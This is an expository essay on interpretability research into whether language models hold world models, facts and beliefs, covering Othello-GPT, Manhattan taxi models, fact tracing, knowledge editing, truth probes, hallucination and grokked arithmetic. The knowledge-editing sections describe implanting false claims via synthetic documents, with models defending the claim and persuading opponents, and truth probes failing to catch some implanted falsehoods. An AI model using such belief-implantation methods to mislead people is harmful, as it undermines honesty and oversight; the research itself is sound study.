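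These experiments also show that a probe can be misleading by itself. For 90 prompts, the researchers built a probe for the unspoken concept and split it into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but exchanging them alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder changed it in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the word directions. So most of what the probe detected had little influence of its own on the answer.

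The model hardly needs these states for many tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. But the model did about as well as before at judging whether a review was positive and on a standard multiple-choice exam. With the directions removed, it also did much better on maths word problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps held information it would otherwise have had to store internally.

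The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of conscious access in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues claim that models have something with a similar function, and take no position on whether models experience anything. They also acknowledge that their method can name only concepts that fit into a single token, which may explain some of the failed exchanges. A bigger gap here concerns the error condition, because the exchanges show that a wrong internal value can produce a wrong answer, but not that the model's ordinary mistakes happen this way.

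### The board behind the moves

A map or a game board is harder to represent than a spider, because the relations between its parts matter too. Millière and Buckner call an internal structure a world model, in a minimal sense, if it mirrors the relations in some domain and the system's success depends on that match. The second condition is essential, because one can find some match between almost any two structures.

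The classic example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list gives the squares in the order the players took them, but not the current colour of any disc, which may have changed several times. Legal moves depend on those colours, so keeping track of them would help the model predict the next move.

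Researchers used simple probes to read the state of the board from the model's activity. They then changed the internal value for one square, as if the disc there had changed colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. No real board matched the altered one, so the predictions depended on the model's internal board and not only on the list of moves. This experiment meets the first two conditions about as clearly as any has.

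Work in 2024 found that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than by following a single consistent procedure. One rule might be that if a player has just taken a corner and the two squares next to it hold discs, those discs now belong to that player. This rule is usually right, but it can fail depending on what lies further along the line. Millière and Buckner take the reliance on conflicting local rules to mean that the model may fail a stricter standard, which requires a world model to be coherent throughout. They add that nobody has shown the model using its representation of the board to try out future moves, which some cognitive scientists also require.

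I take the two findings together to mean that the states for individual squares stand for those squares, but the model updates them by methods that may not always give the same result.

### The streets of Manhattan

A model can almost always make legal moves without having any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of positions. In those positions, a program that picks columns at random always makes a legal move.

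Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, based on whole sequences of moves. Let q be a position, such as an intersection, and let s be any sequence of moves that leads to it. A model has recovered the domain if, for every such q and s,

L_model(s) = L_world(q).

The left side is the set of continuations the model treats as possible after s, and the right side is the set actually possible from q. This gives two tests. The model should allow the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, and different continuations after routes to different intersections.

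Vafa and colleagues applied the new tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they could often find the shortest route. Probes also seemed to detect the taxi's current location. But the models did badly on the new tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when the taxi was forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the map of Manhattan.

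Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of one of these models, trained on random walks through the city, and found a mostly accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the model's activity at least 90% of the time. They then edited the taxi's position in the model's activity so that a different turn would reach the destination. In 200 test scenes, the model chose that turn 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used a random intersection. The model also represented the streets, though less clearly. When the researchers activated the feature for one intersection and fed in a move, the feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets.

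They traced the bad routes to the step in which the model computes its position on the map. The model has to fit features for about 4,500 intersections into 1,600 dimensions, and it packs most of their variation into 244, so the features overlap and activating one partly activates others. Rides in training typically started 9 moves from the destination, but rides in the test that produced the impossible streets typically started 32 moves away. On long rides, the signal for the true intersection can weaken until the signal for a wrong one is stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but illegal at the real one.

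This comes closer to passing the error test than any of the language-model cases. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the model's most active intersection was a wrong one that resembled the true one, and removing its activity cut the probability of an illegal move by 55%. The state was wrong about the taxi's location although nobody had tampered with it, and that error largely caused the bad turn. Other illegal moves had more complicated causes. In another quarter, the right intersection was the most active, but weaker activity from others still produced a bad turn.

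Strengthening the correct position throughout the ride helped, but didn't cure everything. Without it, the model reached its destination on 63% of rides with detours, and with it on 72%. The earlier criticism also holds up well for models that had trained on other kinds of rides:

| Training rides | Intersections read reliably | Streets read correctly | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
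| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with random variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The last two models were the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from the rides they were trained on. Both shortest-path models had learned the direction of the destination and used it, without having much of a map. So next-token prediction can produce a map of Manhattan, but whether it does depends on the data.

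The two papers also differ on what it means for a model to have a map. Vafa and colleagues judge a model by the routes it allows, and by that standard even the random-walk model fails. Beckmann and colleagues judge it by its internal structure and whether it uses that structure. The first standard is better for deciding whether to rely on a model for directions, but the second seems right for deciding whether its states stand for things, since a person can have an accurate map, lose their place on it and take a wrong turn. Beckmann and colleagues' own results also show why use matters. They could read latitude and longitude from the intersection features almost perfectly, but they didn't show that the model uses those coordinates.

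### Orbits without gravity

A model can also represent enough of a domain to predict it and miss the principle behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet. A model that had organised its predictions around Newton's law of gravitation should have found this easy. By that law, the force between two bodies is

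F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. But the model's forces were poor, and the simple formulas that best fitted them were not Newton's law. They even differed from one sample of solar systems to another. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) calls the gap between prediction and an underlying model "even starker" here than in the taxi study.

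The result is less surprising given what the task required. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next, without Newton's explanation of them. Training would not favour a state for force if a description of the orbit predicted equally well. The task also shaped what the taxi model learned. Beckmann and colleagues found that it stores intersections with the same legal turns close together, and that during training it learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart.

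The taxi re-analysis is also a reason for caution about the orbit study. Bad answers on a new task don't prove that the model lacks the relevant structure, because it may have the structure and fail to use it. Still, it is up to those who think the orbit model contains Newton's law to find it there.

### Models' concepts and people's

Even if a model has an internal state for robins, that state may group things differently from a person's concept of a robin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared models' internal states for words with older psychological data on how people sort things into categories. The models' states fell into broadly the same categories that people use, but they only weakly reflected how typical people find each member of a category. For example, people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

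This is a reason not to assume that a state which picks out birds must be organised like the human concept. It doesn't show that the models lack the information. As the Spanish passages suggest, a model may hold a concept in several states, and a comparison that uses only some of those states can miss information in the others.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with people's, rather than examining internal states. They had models rate thousands of words on scales that people had already used, such as how pleasant something is, how much one experiences it by smell, and how much one uses one's hands with it. The models agreed well with people on scales that don't involve the body, less well on the senses, and least well on bodily action. Models also trained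 on images came closer to people on visual scales.

Harnad's argument about grounding gives reason to expect that models will have trouble with words for smells and movements, and Piantadosi and Hill's argument about conceptual roles gives reason to expect that they will do well with words like "justice". Xu and colleagues' results fit both. They fit less well with the view that text gives a model only form, or with the view that it gives a model everything a person has. But a rating is only what a model writes when asked. A model could give a human-like rating for the smell of coffee because people have written so much about it, and the rating alone wouldn't show whether any state in the model stands for coffee.

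## Whether a model holds facts or only likely sentences

A model could have an internal state for Rwanda and another for Burundi without holding the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda. To hold that fact, it also needs a link between the two states that guides its answers.

People who know that Burundi is south of Rwanda can recognise that fact in other words, reject the sentence "Burundi isn't south of Rwanda", and agree that Rwanda is north of Burundi. They can also work out that a lorry going from Rwanda's capital to Burundi's has to drive roughly south. If Shanahan is right that a bare model only encodes which words tend to follow which, then its success with each of these should depend on how much similar text it has seen. So one can test a model by checking whether it still gets a fact right when the fact is reworded, negated, reversed or used in a further inference.

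### How a model recalls a fact

Researchers at Anthropic traced how a small 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". They found two main routes. In one, the words "plays" and "sport" activated features that made the names of sports in general more likely. In the other, Jordan's name activated features for basketball, which made "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. Suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller effect on the other route.

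The model was therefore combining a request for a sport with stored information about Jordan, not just finishing a memorised string. But "Jordan" and "basketball" occur together so often that a sceptic could still call this word association.

A question with an unstated middle step is a better test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". They built a more readable approximation of the model to trace which features influenced which, then tested the resulting hypotheses by intervening in the real model.

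In the trace, "Dallas" activated features for Texas and "capital" activated features for naming a capital, which together led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

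The trace also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to the features for saying "Austin", which the model may have learned from texts that mention the two cities together. This shortcut can't explain "Sacramento", because the prompt still contained "Dallas" when the model gave that answer. The two-step route was strong enough to determine the answer, at least when the researchers manipulated it.

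Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because it worked. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The larger set of swaps described in the previous section, such as swapping "spider" for "ant", worked in most trials but far from all. So models do use stored facts as steps in an inference, but nobody has shown that they always do.

### Changing a fact

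If a model holds a fact, changing the fact should also change its consequences. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed an early method for making such changes in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added noise to the model's representation of a name so that the model stopped giving the right answer. They then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name had the most effect.

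They treated a block of weights W in those layers as a memory that turns a key k, standing for the subject, into a value v, standing for what the model has stored about it. To change a fact, they looked for new weights W′ such that

W′k\* = v\*,

where k\* stands for the Eiffel Tower, say, and v\* for being in Rome, while disturbing what the memory returned for other keys as little as possible. The edited model placed the tower in Rome even when the researchers reworded the prompt. But they noted that the edits ran in one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked for a landmark in Seattle.

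Later work made the method look less like a change of belief. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layer where tracing located a fact poorly predicted which layer was best to edit, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored there. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested whether edits also changed related facts. For example, if a model is edited to output that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also output that Lily-Rose Depp is Jack's sister. Edited models often failed such tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

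These failures may have more to do with the editing than with how models normally hold facts. A crude change to a few weights could alter one answer without updating related ones. To find out, researchers need to compare this kind of editing with a method closer to ordinary training.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried persuasive prompts, a newer way of editing weights directly, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, were written as if from a world in which the claim was true.

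They then tested whether the model used the claim when the task didn't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and document training both worked well for most claims, but direct editing did poorly.

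The difference between the prompted model and the model trained on documents appeared when the researchers challenged the claim. They told each model to ignore what it had been taught and answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim. The prompted model often gave the claim up, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. In a separate test on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning of up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference.

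This is good evidence that a model can hold a claim, true or false, in a way that affects much more than one sentence. It is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the researchers wrote the imagined worlds with supporting detail and implications, so the documents may have stated some of the consequences outright. Still, writing oven software is a very different task from continuing a textbook. Slocum and colleagues also found that training on paraphrases of the same description generalised less well than training on varied documents. A model seems to connect a claim to other things mainly when it was trained on the claim in many settings.

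Claims that contradicted basic science held less firmly. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find the error in a passage that stated the law, the same model identified the law as false. Queloz and Beckmann warn that many parallel mechanisms make it harder to say what a model as a whole believes, and there may be no single right answer.

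### Facts that run one way

The best-known failure to hold a fact properly is the "reversal curse". Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then output the title when given Hawthorne's name, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they assigned his name no higher a probability than a random name.

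Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time. When given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

A system with one consistent set of probabilities for who composed what couldn't have this problem. If A is the composer and B is the piece, then

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B),

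so learning that Hawthorne composed this piece would automatically make him the likely answer when someone asks about the piece. But next-token prediction doesn't enforce this relation inside the model. Training on "Hawthorne … *Abyssal Melodies*" changes what the model does after reading "Hawthorne". It needn't change what the model does after reading "*Abyssal Melodies*". Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for simplified transformers in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the "Reversal Curse" via Training Dynamics*.

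Berglund and colleagues also found that the models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. So the models can recognize that "A is B" and "B is A" can state the same fact, but they lack a way to apply that ability during training, when the weights change.

The remedies mostly add the missing direction to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact, and this greatly reduced the problem. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) had a model work out consequences of its training documents and added these to the training data, which also helped.

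Neither remedy changes what a model learns from seeing a fact stated once, in one order. This matters little for famous facts, because people write them in both orders. A reasoning model may also be able to get around the problem by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, much as people run through part of the alphabet to work out which letter comes before Q.

I think the reversal curse is evidence for the sceptic, but only about particular facts. If a model can answer only in the order it was trained on, it has stored something closer to a likely sentence than to a fact. The Dallas result shows that models can use other stored facts more flexibly.

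### Whether models mark statements as true

Researchers have also looked for a more general state that marks whether the statement a model is reading is true. They train a probe on the model's activity while it reads true and false statements, then test it on statements about new subjects. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated one such experiment on LLaMA 30b, an early open model, and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

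| Statements tested | Accuracy, across three layers |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated facts, with no negated statements in the probe's training set | 37–41% |
| Negated facts, after training that included negated company facts | 53–60% |
| Facts about companies | 72–77% |
| Negated company facts, with no negated statements in the probe's training set | 43–56% |
| Negated company facts, after training that included negated science facts | 57–63% |

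In the third row and the last row, the training set also included the original, positive versions of the statements, but the probes still did badly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but isn't truth itself.

A score of 37% is stranger than a score of 50%, because it means that the probe was often reading truth backwards. *Truth is Universal*, which reports later work on newer models, offers an explanation. Suppose τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. The model's activity for a statement is then roughly

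μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is an average, t_G is a direction for truth in general, and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips when the statement contains "not".

If all the training statements are positive, p is always +1, so the probe can't separate the two directions and learns their sum, t_G + t_P. On a negated statement, the second part has the opposite sign. If the directions are at right angles, the probe's score is proportional to

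τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

and when t_P is the longer of the two, the probe gets the statement wrong. A classifier that takes both directions into account separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

The product τp depends only on whether the statement without "not" is true, so it is +1 for both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These models therefore seem to carry information about both whether the earth and orbiting the sun belong together and whether the whole sentence is true. The first is roughly what a sceptic would expect from a model of likely words, but the second is harder to get from word association alone.

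The probes therefore failed partly because of their own flaws, and their failure doesn't show that the model couldn't handle "not". A better probe's success shows only that the information is present in the model.

Slocum and colleagues used truth probes to test false claims they had implanted in models by training on synthetic documents. Ordinary probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes specifically to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even the probes that found a difference may not have detected disbelief. One appeared to rely partly on how normal a statement seemed,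 and the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a state would have to meet to count as a belief. A model can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state should be right about things the model has had ample opportunity to learn. Otherwise it couldn't help explain why the model does so well. Accuracy isn't enough, because on any list of well-established facts, "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by most Westerners".

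Coherence requires the state to be consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident that it is both.

Uniformity means one method of reading a model's internal state should work for cities, numbers and job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein admit this is partly a practical standard. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, it might have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't read them in a new subject where they didn't already know the answers.

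"Use" means that the state should guide the model's output as a belief would. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella or a newspaper out into the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should give worse advice.

The evidence for accuracy is good for simple statements, but the evidence for coherence is mixed. Later probes handle negation much better than the first ones did, but the reversal curse is a failure of coherence, and the small models in Dragonevskiy's betting study gave inconsistent probabilities to claims and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, in which the direction for truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. The two-direction account makes that result seem less damaging and fits Herrmann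 and Levinstein's expectation that better methods might find uniformity where simple probes hadn't.

Use is the hardest standard to test, because a belief can affect almost anything a model writes. For example, a deceptive model would also do better with true beliefs, but its answers would look quite different from an honest model's. Marks and Tegmark made models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing the supposed truth direction. This is fairly direct evidence of use, but only in the narrow task of labelling statements true or false.

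The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence that a model uses an internal state, though the state is of a different kind. The model used a link between Dallas and Texas, and the researchers didn't need to find a general mark of truth to show this. Many facts could be held as links of this kind. A model might have millions of usable links but only a patchy ability to judge whether a sentence is true. Under the definition of holding a fact used here, the links matter more than this ability, so a model can hold some facts even if it falls well short of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

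### Whether holding facts amounts to belief

Many philosophers think beliefs must also combine with desires to produce actions. If I believe it's raining and want to stay dry, I take an umbrella. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein accept some version of this, so they divide the question in two.

Goldstein and Levinstein think models clearly have internal representations of the world, and argue that models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for such representations. They leave open whether models also have stable dispositions to act, which would require a chatbot's outputs to be stable enough that pursuing goals was the best explanation of them. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive, but not decisive. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, infer that a chatbot has beliefs directly from the fact that it answers questions.

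Goldstein and Levinstein's caution seems reasonable for belief in the full sense. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that a model holds facts, because an internal state can guide answers across many uses whether or not the system wants anything.

In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on the separate question of whether they understand what belief and knowledge are. In one task, a person states a belief and then asks the model whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did much better when the question attributed the false belief to a third person.

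The models usually erred by correcting the belief instead of confirming that the person held it. This suggests a poor grasp of belief, or perhaps a habit from post-training, which rewards models for correcting users. But it isn't a sign that the models lack facts. To correct a claim, a model has to treat it as false, so some of these errors are evidence that the model held the relevant fact and applied it at the wrong moment.

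### Guessing

Language models also state falsehoods fluently, which people call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that some hallucination follows from the statistics of training, even if the training text contains no errors.

They compare writing a correct answer with the easier job of judging whether a given answer is correct. Anyone who can reliably write correct answers can also use that ability to judge them, so a model that judges badly must also write badly. Roughly,

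error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging,

minus some correction terms, where the judging test consists half of correct answers and half of random errors.

A model sometimes has no way to judge whether an answer is correct. For example, no rule connects a person's name to their date of birth, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen. The proportion of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will be asked for one it hasn't seen. If 20% of them appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This result assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text fairly well. A model could avoid all such errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly.

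Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a better expected score than honesty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With confidence c, the expected score from answering is

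c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model produced "Pickleball", although Batkin isn't a known athlete. When asked the same thing as a chatbot, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When the model acts as an assistant, features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model output a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

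The same mechanism can also lead to false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them made it decline to answer. These interventions had to be quite strong, and turning on the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so this mechanism is only part of the explanation.

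A false answer of this kind shows that the model doesn't hold that fact and that it misjudged its own knowledge. It is weak evidence about whether the model holds other facts. Repeating the question can help distinguish a guess from a mistaken belief. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. By contrast, a model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F keeps giving that same wrong temperature and uses it when planning a bakery.

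People's memories fail some of these tests too, since the wording of a question can alter what they remember. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group. Memory for a brief event is probably easier to disturb than the knowledge that Paris is in France. Slocum and colleagues' models likewise held some claims much more firmly than others.

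## How models add, and whether they can say how

One procedure gives the answer to every sum, whereas a model can only memorise birthdays. Addition is therefore a good test of whether a model has memorised answers, learned a collection of shortcuts or learned a principle. Researchers have also traced in unusual detail how models add.

### A network that stopped memorising

Sometimes a neural network memorises its training examples, gets nearly everything else wrong for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting new examples right. Researchers call this "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

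Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what had happened inside such a network. They trained it on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 is one full turn and 17 more. The network, a single-layer transformer, received two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict the answer, so its task was next-token prediction with a tiny vocabulary.

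There are 12,769 possible sums of this kind, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. The researchers had not given it a rule for addition or any indication that the tokens stood for numbers.

### Adding by turning

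The network's method is easiest to follow on an ordinary circle. Each number becomes an angle, with 113 making a full turn. So 70 becomes 223.0° and 60 becomes 191.2°. Together they make 414.2°, which points in the same direction as 54.2°, the angle for 17. Because directions repeat every 360°, the network needs no separate step for subtracting 113.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. With w = 360°/113,

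cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

For 70 and 60, the first line gives 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59, which is the cosine of 54.2°.

To turn this direction back into a number, the network gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1, its maximum, when c is correct. But the cosine is very flat near its maximum, so 18 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer, 17.

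The solution is to use several circles that turn at different speeds. On the circle with frequency k, each step of 1 is k times as large, so w_k = k × 360°/113. The network adds up the scores from all the circles:

score(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where α_k is the weight it gives to each circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, a few of the candidates for 70 + 60 score as follows:

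| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

On the first circle, neighbouring numbers are almost 45° apart, which is enough to separate 17 from 18. But eight steps of that size come very close to a full turn, so 17 and 25 are at almost the same point on this circle. The second and fifth circles separate them. No wrong answer scores well on all five circles, and the next-highest answers, 33 and 1, score only about half as high as 17.

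A formula can fit a network's answers without being how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues tested this one by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. These results are hard to explain unless the network was adding in this way.

### What happened before the jump

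Knowing the method also let the researchers look for it earlier in training. At each stage they measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit for adding grew steadily, but accuracy on new sums hardly moved because the memorised answers were still interfering. Accuracy jumped only in the last stage, when the network removed them.

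The network probably shed them because of weight decay, which penalises large weights during training and so favours simple solutions. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks didn't grok. With enough examples, the delay disappeared, and performance on old and new sums improved together.

Beckmann and Queloz treat this circuit as the clearest case of a model grasping a principle, because one compact procedure replaced thousands of separate facts and covered all the sums left out of training. They call this understanding "crystallised" because it stays fixed once training ends, and contrast it with the "fluid" ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem.

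A pupil who understood clock arithmetic could switch to a clock with 114 hours, or work out what to add to 60 to get 17, but this network can't receive those questions as input. It has a principle in the sense of a procedure that works for every case in its domain, but that domain is only addition on one clock.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing a network's training settings could produce different circuits for the same sums. But the paper, as its title suggests, looks for a single abstract algorithm behind them.

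Researchers can also miss a principle by looking for it in the wrong form. Networks grok multiplication modulo a prime as well, but for some time their method looked much messier than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), it looked messy because of the mathematical tool researchers were using. A tool suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition.

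The trick, as with logarithms, is to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² (9, which leaves a remainder of 2) and 4 is 3⁴ (81, which leaves a remainder of 4). Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, or 729, which leaves a remainder of 1. This is correct, because 2 × 4 is 8, which also leaves a remainder of 1. If researchers had stopped at the messy picture, they might have concluded that the network had no principle for multiplication.

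### A bag of shortcuts

A language model has to learn much more than one kind of sum, and it also has more room to memorise. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four general models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without extra training in arithmetic.

To find the parts of the model that matter, they copied activity from one prompt into another. For example, they saved one component's activity while the model ran on "21 + 17 =", then put it into the same component while the model ran on "226 − 68 =". If the model's output shifted away from 158 and towards 38, that component was important for the answer. Repeating this throughout the model gave them a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could already solve.

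They then examined the circuit's individual neurons, the simple units that make up a layer. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers of Llama3-8B, roughly 1.5% of the layer, did most of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. One became active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the numbers or the answer fitted some other pattern.

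None of these rules can do a subtraction by itself, but together they can narrow the answer down. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one rule limits the answer to between 150 and 180, and another limits it to numbers ending in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule with a narrower range could pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a real algorithm.

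Their interventions support this. Switching off all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The drop was only partial, as one would expect if several rules support each answer. When the researchers instead switched off the neurons that should matter for a particular sum, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other neurons.

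The sums the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right. This is surprising, since one might expect the model to fail on sums to which few rules apply. In the sums it got wrong, the matching neurons gave less support to the correct answer, and some did not respond when they should have.

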